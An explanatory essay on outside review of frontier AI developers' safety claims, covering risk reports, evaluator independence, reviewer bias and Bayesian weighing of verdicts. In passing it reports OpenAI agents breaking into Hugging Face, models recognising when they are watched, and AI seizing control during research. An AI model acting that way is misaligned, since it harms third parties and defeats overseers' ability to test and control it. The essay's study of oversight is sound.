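# Expert review and independent checking of AI developers' safety claims

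## What developers claim and who can check it

A company that builds a powerful AI model usually supplies the evidence that the model is safe. It designs the tests, runs them, decides which results to publish and judges the overall risk, while it has a product to sell. In external review, people whom the developer does not employ examine that work. This can range from commenting on a document to working in the developer's offices for months with nearly the same access as an employee. The practice is young and largely voluntary, and reviewers and companies have not yet agreed on common standards.

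Reviewers examine safety claims, which are developers' statements that a system, or the way people use it, carries no more than a stated risk. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made such a claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), which puts the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development at "very low". A risk report is a document in which a developer argues from evidence to a stated level of risk. Anthropic worried that a model able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up weapons development, or AI development itself, enough to upset the balance of power between countries. A model with dangerous goals of its own might also use its role in research to take control away from people.

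The argument for the rating is that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that no other field was close to automation either. It considered a catastrophe of this sort very unlikely without full automation.

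Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence for the step about the entry-level researcher, and three of them were weak. On one in-house set of research tasks, the model had scored at or near the maximum, so the set was no longer useful for telling a good model from a better one. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. A chart of progress over time suggested a steady pace, but Anthropic had low confidence in it. The model did still fail about half of the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software tasks. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. The rating depended mainly on that survey,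 as METR observed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a non-profit evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models or reviews the evidence about them.

Readers of the public document must take much of this on trust. Outsiders cannot rerun the in-house tests, see the sixteen sets of answers, or tell whether 0.6 was the right threshold, which the designer of the tests chose by judgment. Anthropic gave the survey questions to METR but did not print them in the report. Their wording matters because the lowest probability on offer was "less than 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. Even if all sixteen were right, the rating depends on two more premises: that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and that nothing short of full automation is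 dangerous. The public document contains little argument for either.

A company can also leave information out of its report. Five of the sixteen survey respondents changed their answers after Anthropic went back to them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card (the technical document that accompanies a release), but not beside the survey result in the risk report. One appendix to the risk report contains only a note that Anthropic has redacted it. Redaction, the removal of specified confidential information, at least shows readers that something is missing, unlike a silent omission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, thought well of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. But his good opinion, given in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), depended on the presumption that the company had not silently left out the worst parts.

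Safety claims also go out of date. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to a news item carried by the trading platform Webull. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was also seeing signs that its models were getting better at automated research at an accelerating rate.

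### Three kinds of claim

The February rating is a claim about what a model can do. Anthropic gave the model's limits as its only reason for the rating, and an outsider can check such a claim by testing the model. Outsiders can also test claims about how a model tends to behave, such as that it does not pursue hidden goals, but this is harder. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who fears that models now recognise their situation so well that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe no one is watching.

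Other claims concern safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring, security and access limits that surround a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that block exchanges that could help someone build a biological weapon. In its August report, the company disclosed a gap in them, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. In its February report, published during this period, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, with exemptions for vetted users, among its protections. An outsider testing the filters on the public product could have found that they worked well and still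 missed the gap, because checking a safeguard also requires knowing where the company has switched it on.

A company may also claim that it followed its own policy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks, and in February it judged that its models' research abilities were below the level at which the policy recommends stronger protections. A reviewer checking this kind of claim needs memos, dates, logs and interviews, but may not need access to the model. Because the company writes its own policy, the policy could be weak, and a company that fully complies with a weak policy can still create a great deal of risk.

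Whoever commissions a review should identify which kind of claim is being checked before choosing a reviewer. Someone who is excellent at drawing out a model's hidden abilities may not know how to audit a decision, and readers easily mistake a favourable finding about one model's limits for a favourable finding about the company.

### Confirming the work or testing the claim

The developers have a classification of their own for outside checks. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), and the Forum is an association of AI developers, so the document mainly describes what its member firms do or have considered doing. It covers capabilities and safeguards. It leaves out regulatory compliance and the wider practice of auditing. (An audit is a review against a stated standard, with access to non-public information and a formal conclusion.)

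The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing the claim by other methods, which it calls "robustness". In confirmation, the assessor works within the developer's framework. For the February claim, the assessor could rerun the in-house tests to see whether they again give 0.613 (replication), ask whether those tests measure research ability at all (methodology review), or trace the reasoning from the scores and the survey to the words "very low" (holistic review). In a robustness assessment, the assessor runs its own tests or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would.

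Confirmation takes fewer resources, and sometimes it is all an outsider can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company, when preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, investigated how dangerous a hostile user could make it by further training. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for experiments of that size, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, and their comments led to changes in the experiment. However, an assessor who only confirms results inherits the developer's view of what to look for. The Forum concedes that a holistic review works from documents, which describe the design a company intended and may not match the system it operates. For example, someone reading Anthropic's documents in February would have found the classifiers described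 there.

The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but that a model near one may need both kinds of check. Opus 4.6 had just passed the score that Anthropic used to rule out research ability, so by the industry's own reasoning it may have needed both.

The Forum also counts "supplementation" as a use of outsiders, in which experts lend the developer skills or staff that it lacks. This is useful, but it isn't a check, because the outsider is helping to produce the evidence. One organisation can easily end up both supplementing a developer's work and reviewing it. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, helped to develop virology tests that Anthropic relied on in February. By October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator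 METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

An outsider can also make its own assessment of the risk, rather than start from something the developer has said or done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted this approach. METR chose the question, which was the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the developers, and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Such an assessment can identify a threat that a company never thought to mention, whereas a reviewer of the company's argument has to notice that the threat is missing. But an independent estimate may leave the company's own reasoning unexamined, and the company will go on using that reasoning for its next model. The reasoning can be inadequate even when an outsider agrees with the conclusion. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's February rating but found the evidence in Anthropic's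 report inadequate to establish it.

### Who the checkers are

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. The closest checkers available are colleagues outside the team that made the claim. They know the system, can read everything, and often know which result worried the team, but they also have salaries, shares and friendships at stake. A rival laboratory can also do the checking, and the term "peer checking" covers both. A rival has the hardware and skills that most outsiders lack. It would seem to benefit from finding fault, but its own models may be checked next, and it may not want to show a competitor how it runs its tests.

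Non-profit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio have access to several companies' models and can compare them, but they could lose that access. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that it has reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies because it works with unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power, though it otherwise takes no payment from them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Evaluators also have little bargaining power. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the company's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

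Commercial firms have large staffs and experience in other industries, but they have a conflict of interest when the developer they evaluate is a client they could lose. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. The press releases did not address the conflict, according to NPR.

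Government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both work with OpenAI. They may know things that no company knows, especially in classified fields such as weapons. But where no law requires a developer to give them access, they depend on its goodwill, much as the non-profits do. They also answer to governments that may want their national industry to prosper.

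Independence here means freedom from pay, access, career or social ties that would make one verdict worse for the reviewer than another. No one on this list is fully independent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the people who know enough to judge have usually worked with the people they are judging. This is a reason to test reviewers as well as claims, for example with a back-check, a second examination of a sample of a reviewer's work. It doesn't mean that any particular reviewer is a deferential expert (colloquially a yes-man), someone who tends to endorse the developer's view regardless of the evidence.

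### From thin testing to embedded evaluators

In 2024 critics of the industry complained that companies barely used external evaluators. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind had given outside groups some weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off. This was about the best example of external evaluation. Much of the rest was red-teaming, in which a handful of specialists might each spend ten hours trying to provoke bad behaviour, whereas a serious set of evaluations can take thousands of hours to develop. OpenAI later described its record more favourably, saying it had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models ever since GPT-4.

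On 28 October 2025 METR published its first review of a developer's risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Unlike testing a model before launch, this review involved examining an argument. METR's list of publications shows four more such reviews by November 2026, all of Anthropic's reports.

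On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the advance of its models. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, the first step of his plan was the embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for a sustained period, with nearly as much access as an employee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that day that his company would do the same.

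The pledges came after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR later investigated the break-in.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research argued for embedding evaluators in AI companies. The Hugging Face incident, it said, arose well before there was a finished model to test, so an outsider who saw only the final version could not have caught it. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

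Anthropic and OpenAI have so far arranged outside review differently. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It also gave up most of its power to change, delay or block what that team publishes. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the work and called the organisations credible partners. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had met its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that both companies had signed in the meantime, but held that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Both companies still choose their own reviewers, as experts complained to Reuters.

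## Why experts come to agree with the company they review

A company that picks its own reviewer can get a favourable verdict without anyone lying. Some reviewers know what the client hopes to hear and lean towards it. Others come to see the evidence as the client does and sincerely believe what they sign. A reviewer may also reasonably agree because the client knows its own system better. A rule against dishonesty only helps with the first group, so it matters why a reviewer agrees.

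### A subordinate judged by agreement

Using a formal economic model, Prendergast (1993) found in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have a reason to conform to their boss's opinion when the boss judges their performance subjectively.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design or the size of a risk. An employee can investigate it, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. He wants to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn the true number, so he can only compare her estimate with his. He therefore pays her more the closer her report comes to his own estimate.

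This works well enough while the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Her best guess at his estimate is then the same as her best guess at the truth, so she gains by working hard. Once she has a hint of his opinion, she earns most by predicting his estimate, so she shifts her report toward what she thinks he believes.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose she investigates and estimates a risk at 10 points on some scale, with a typical error of 1 point. The boss's estimate has a typical error of 2 points. She overhears something suggesting that he puts the risk at 4, and such hints are typically off by about 1 point. If she is honest, she gives the hint a little weight, because the boss does know something. As evidence about the risk, her own estimate has an error variance of 1 and the hint has one of 4 + 1 = 5. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance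 gives (10 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 9. But if she wants to match the boss, the weights swap, because the hint is better evidence of his estimate than her own figure is. She then reports (10 × 0.2 + 4 × 1) / 1.2 = 5, and the boss, whose estimate was 4, feels confirmed.

Suppose that she also dislikes misreporting. Her lost pay grows with the square of her report's distance from 5, and her discomfort grows with the square of its distance from 9. If pay matters *k* times as much to her as honesty, her best report is (5*k* + 9) / (*k* + 1). When the two matter equally, she reports 7. If the boss then triples the bonus, she reports 6. If he abolishes it, she reports 9, but only her conscience gives her a reason to do the work behind the 10. The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty, and Prendergast concluded that it may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

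Other economists have disputed how general the dilemma is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to tell the truth. Bigger rewards also do not always make the problem worse. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees competing for promotion, where a firm may respond to the problem by making the promotion worth more. Yes-men appear in their model when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards.

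AI risk fits that condition closely. A developer that rates a catastrophe as very unlikely has a firm opinion, but a year without one is little evidence that the rating was right, since almost any rating short of alarm would have led us to expect the same. Claims about safeguards are easier to check, because if a reviewer endorses a filter and someone breaks it the following week, everyone can see the mistake.

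Hired reviewers are also rewarded for agreeing, though less directly, because developers decide whom to invite back but don't tie pay to agreement. The boss in Prendergast's model also wants the truth, so a yes-man wastes his money, whereas a developer with a launch date may be content with agreement. This weakens the reply by Ewerhart and Schmitz, because nobody will write a contract to secure an honest report unless someone wants one.

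A post on Overcoming Bias also objected to the model, arguing that a boss who wanted independent estimates would hide his own opinion until the last moment, yet the bosses of real yes-men usually make theirs plain. One explanation in the post is that these bosses have bosses too, who take agreement among subordinates as a sign of competence, and that even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers. The objection makes the model more useful for AI, because someone who reviews a risk report knows the developer's rating before starting work, and the developer will show the verdict to investors, customers and governments.

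### Experts who believe their own verdicts

The employee in the example knows that she is shading her report. Real experts often seem not to know.

In court, the two sides' experts tend to reach conclusions that suit whoever hired them. Lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, as the Association for Psychological Science explained in *Predicting Sexual Crime*, so this pattern alone doesn't show that being hired changes anyone's mind. To test whether it does, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

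The experts all scored the same four historical cases, according to Big Think. They used Hare's Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R, a test that predicts whether a sex offender will offend again. Both are standard instruments, which should leave less room for sympathy than an unstructured opinion would, but experts who thought they were working for the prosecution still tended to give higher risk scores. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the team was surprised by how easily it found the effect. Psychologists call the effect adversarial allegiance, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* distinguishes it from deliberate slanting, which would break the profession's ethical codes.

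Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran a similar test on 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, and decided whether the company's treatment complied. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved 29% of the accounts and the investor's approved 21%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also gave valuations that favoured the company more, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

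The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and an auditor might defend being slightly more cautious on an investor's behalf, although the accounting rules were the same for both groups. But the auditors were under very little pressure, since the client existed only in a questionnaire and they had no fee to lose and no one to face afterwards. Having half of the auditors give their own valuation before judging the company's accounts made no significant difference, though one might expect it to protect their judgment.

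Moore and colleagues then looked at the causes in two experiments with 112 paid volunteers each. In each group of four, two volunteers played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two advised them. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to that of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Although the advisers had nothing to gain by favouring their clients at this point, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

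The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their figures by about $130,000, but their figures were on average $4.2 million below the professors'. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on reviewers to declare or correct for their own biases.

The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat fee, others earned more if their client got a better deal, and a third group could hope for extra business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations, but they did affect the public reports. Advisers who hoped for more business endorsed the client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other two groups. But two thirds of the changes they proposed would have made the client's valuation more extreme,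 so a reviewer who asks for many changes may still be favoring the client.

In the last experiment, everyone received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The sellers' advisers again gave much higher private valuations than the buyers' advisers, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million, and acquaintance made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their client deviated in the client's favour by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.11).

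These experiments don't rule out effects of money and friendship. Each had only 56 advisers spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes of small talk is a poor substitute for ten years of friendship. A much larger field experiment in Gujarat found that auditors reported more truthfully after a reform changed who chose, paid and checked them. The adviser experiments do show that a flat fee and a bonus for accuracy were not enough to undo the effect of having taken a side.

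### How a company's view reaches its reviewer

A company's choice of expert can affect the conclusion before the review begins. If half the qualified experts think a risk is low, a company that asks around will find one of them, and that expert can then write a sincere and careful review. Murrie and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude this kind of selection, so in ordinary practice selection adds to the effect they measured. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and Reuters reported that it did so before settling what evaluators could see or how they would report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked Faculty for its opinions, but outsiders can't tell, because they don't know whom else the company considered.

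The most familiar worry is about fees, and it applies mainly to commercial reviewers such as Accenture. Non-profits that take no fee avoid this problem, but the flat-fee advisers in the experiments still took their clients' side.

For a non-profit, access to unreleased models is probably worth more than money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have "this very privileged access" but know that "it comes at a cost". Reviewers may fear losing access for unselfish reasons. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in together and acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. A reviewer in that position softens a sentence so that someone can carry out the next investigation. This is harder to guard against than greed,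 because the reviewer can defend it as in the public interest.

The hope of a job at the company also influences reviewers, though more slowly. AI companies want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, and can usually pay them more. People also commonly move from AI companies to evaluators. METR's chief executive, for example, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Former employees bring knowledge that an outsider would take months to acquire. Someone who hopes to be hired next year has a more direct reason to be agreeable than a former employee, who may have left because of disagreements with the company. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators who are embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make embedded evaluators more dependent on a single company.

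Reviewers and developers also share friends and funders. Much of the field comes from a small community that worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and the foundation Open Philanthropy has given money to both OpenAI and Apollo Research. These ties could bias a review in either direction. A reviewer may be reluctant to embarrass friends at a laboratory, or to report that a model is harmless when their funders think AI may kill everyone. People with the same background are also likely to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones, which could happen even if none of them cared what the others thought.

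The developer's greater knowledge is the hardest cause of agreement to address, because deferring to someone who knows more is often right. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, include this among the reasons for conformity, because an instruction carries information that a sensible person cannot ignore, even when their own evidence contradicts it. In Prendergast's model the boss knows less than the employee, whereas a developer usually knows more than an outside reviewer.

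Suppose that the developer's typical error is 1 point and the reviewer's is 2, and that the reviewer's own work gives a rating of 10 while the developer's published rating is 4. An honest reviewer should report (10 × 0.25 + 4 × 1) / 1.25 = 5.2. A yes-man would report 4. The honest and dishonest reports differ by 1.2 points, compared with four in the earlier example, and few readers of a review could detect so small a difference. The calculation also assumes that the developer's 4 is its sincere best estimate. If the developer has deliberately skewed its rating, the report of an honest reviewer who defers to its expertise will be skewed too.

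### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had touched a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew could not reach, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

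The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe to use. It served much the same purpose as an AI developer's risk report. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

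BAE had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these unfinished entries, hazard H73, was the danger of a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, according to the inquiry's criticisms, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. The project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ endorsed it without properly examining it.

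BAE's misleading account explains why a trusting adviser would agree, but not why QinetiQ was so trusting. QinetiQ advised the ministry, which was BAE's customer, so it had no obvious need to please BAE. The ministry, however, needed a finished safety case and was under financial pressures and cuts that Haddon-Cave counted among the organisational causes of the loss. The faults he listed in safety cases, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* summarises, suggest how reviewers come to agree in such a setting. People write the case to reach the desired answer, that the aircraft is safe, and auditors tend to check how the document was produced instead of its content.

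A reviewer who went through the list of hazards would have seen how many were still open, whatever BAE said in the meetings, so this case doesn't need a subtle theory of bias to explain it. The inquiry found BAE and the project team substantially responsible and QinetiQ partly responsible. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if BAE were right, the safety case was still unfinished and the endorsement of it empty. The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement on his *Nimrod Review*.

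QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer in the sense that people usually ask about, which is uncomfortable for anyone who commissions a review of an AI system. Independence left QinetiQ free to object, but it had to read the documents to find anything to object to.

### Whether dependence makes evaluators useful to the companies

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligent AI go further than alleging bias, and say that evaluators' dependence on AI companies makes them useful to those companies. They argue that non-profits and government institutes spend charitable and public money on testing the companies' products for free, while the companies gain a reputation for openness and can still ignore the results. They also say that testing shifts the burden of proof, because outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous when the company ought to have to show that its research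 is safe. And since an evaluator that raises the alarm may lose its access, the public can wrongly take an evaluator's silence as a sign that a model is safe.

Defenders of evaluators reply that a law requiring outside checks will be useless unless someone already knows how to do them. They also say that expertise is scarce, so some people will inevitably move between evaluators and companies, and that critics should judge evaluators by their conduct instead of their former employers or housemates. They argue that the need to protect their reputation discourages evaluators from deferring to companies. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". If an evaluator always agreed with developers, its reports would soon be worthless, even to the developers. Reputation can also reward dissent directly. Kim and Ryu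 argue that when only the expert knows how good their own information is, the expert may defy an instruction to appear talented.

The charge is too strong if it means that evaluators can't criticise the companies they depend on. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October even though METR had criticised its February report, so it doesn't punish all criticism. But METR had agreed with the rating itself, and criticism of a company's reasoning harms the company much less than a verdict that would delay a product. Better evidence against the charge would be a company inviting back a reviewer who had rejected a rating the company needed for a launch.

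The claim about usefulness is better supported, but it proves less than the campaigners want. A favourable review helps a company whether or not the reviewer was biased, and if the review is right, the company deserves the help. The harm comes when readers apply a verdict on one model to the whole company, and an evaluator can contribute to that without writing anything false.

The argument that concern for reputation keeps reviewers honest has a similar gap. Reviewers' reputations suffer only for errors that come to light, and the errors that matter most here may not come to light until it is too late. Concern for reputation also works best on people who know they are shading their reports. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' first experiment had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its disgrace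 would stick to them. Their consent form even had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Worry about their reputations may have made them all stricter, and they rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, but those who imagined working for the company were still more lenient than the rest.

Published disagreement also needs careful reading. If dissent makes a reviewer look competent, some reviewers will dissent for show, most safely on small points. Counting a reviewer's objections therefore reveals little. A better test is whether the company's accepting any of them would have changed the rating or the decision to release.

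Evaluators can also reduce their dependence by acting together. In September 2026 they issued a public letter setting out minimum conditions, including control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. A developer can easily replace one critical evaluator with a more agreeable one, but it gains much less if the replacement insists on the same terms.

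## How much a favourable review should raise confidence

A favourable review should raise confidence in a safety claim only if the reviewer might have objected to a bad one. If an expert approves whatever a developer puts forward, a reader should be as worried after the approval as before. Most reviewers catch some bad claims, but all of them miss things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much their approval should raise confidence.

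Call a safety claim flawed if the real risk is higher than the developer states, and sound if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a claim is flawed once a reviewer has passed it equals the share of all passes that go to flawed claims:

P(flawed | pass) = P(pass | flawed) × P(flawed) / [P(pass | flawed) × P(flawed) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(pass | flawed) is the proportion of flawed claims that the reviewer lets through.

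### A single verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a claim has a 20% chance of being flawed before anyone reviews it, and that a careful reviewer passes 30% of flawed claims and 90% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, the reviewer passes 60 of the 200 flawed ones and 720 of the 800 sound ones. Flawed claims make up 60 of the 780 passes, so a pass from this reviewer lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7.7%.

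Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is a deferential expert who passes everything, and the reader cannot tell. Flawed claims now pass 65% of the time (halfway between 30% and 100%) and sound ones 95%. That makes 130 flawed claims among 890 passes, or 14.6%, so the doubt about the reviewer has removed more than half of the reassurance.

The possibility that a reviewer is deferential weakens a favourable verdict as evidence, but not an adverse one. The careful reviewer rejects 140 of the 200 flawed claims and 80 of the 800 sound ones, so a rejection raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 64%. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of being deferential, the expected numbers of rejections halve to 70 and 40, but the chance of a flaw after a rejection is still 64%, because a deferential reviewer never rejects a claim. Flawed claims are rejected less often, however, with the reviewer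 catching on average only 35% of them instead of 70%.

Someone who doubts a reviewer's independence should therefore discount the praise and take the criticism at face value. This assumes that no reviewer objects for the sake of it. If there were a 10% chance that an otherwise careful reviewer rejects every claim, perhaps to look rigorous, an unfavourable review would raise the chance of a flaw to only 49%.

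### Several verdicts

A developer can try to reassure its readers by hiring more reviewers. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers have in common and which verdicts the developer shows. The table continues the same example and gives the chance that a claim is flawed after favourable verdicts in four situations.

| Reviewers hired | All careful, all pass the claim | Each has a separate 50% chance of deferring, all pass | One shared 50% chance that all defer, all pass | All careful, developer shows one pass and hides the rest |
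|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 7.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 19.5% |

Three passes from careful reviewers reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.9%, but only if one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. In the fourth column, all three reviewers depend on the developer for the same thing, such as access to its models, and either all of them defer to it or none do. Three passes then leave a 12.9% chance of a flaw, hardly less than after one pass from such a reviewer.

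Unanimous approval from ten reviewers who share this dependence is slightly less reassuring than approval from one. Careful reviewers sometimes reject sound claims, so ten of them would all approve a sound claim only about 35% of the time. When all ten approve a claim, the probability that they are deferring rises from 50% to 78%, so their unanimity is stronger evidence of deference than of the claim's soundness.

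The last column shows what happens when a developer shops for a favourable opinion among careful, honest reviewers. The developer hires three of them separately, shows one favourable verdict and doesn't mention the others. At least one of the three will pass a flawed claim 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and a sound one 99.9% of the time. A reader who knows that three were hired should therefore put the chance of a flaw at 14.1%, while a reader who knows of only one reviewer will put it at 7.7%. If the two hidden verdicts were both adverse, the chance of a flaw given all three verdicts is 80%. If a developer hires ten reviewers and shows one favourable verdict, that verdict is almost no evidence that the claim is sound, because the developer could have found one for nearly any claim.

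Going back to the same reviewer also weakens a favourable result if the developer does so only after unwelcome answers. Anthropic went back to some respondents in its February survey, and how much this weakens the result depends on whether it would also have gone back to people whose answers supported its rating. The problem is different when a developer hires only one reviewer but can veto publication. A favourable review that it publishes is as strong evidence as it would be without the veto, but readers may never see an unfavourable one.

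### What happens when editors plant errors

The 30% pass rate in the example is an assumption. The best evidence about real pass rates comes from medical journals, whose editors have deliberately added flaws to papers and sent them out for review. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to how many weaknesses they noticed, and neither did hiding the authors' names from them. The result for signing is disappointing because it is an easy way to make reviewers answerable for their work.

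A larger trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on 607 reviewers who received up to three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught a biased method of assigning participants to groups, one of the most serious flaws a randomised trial can have. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them.

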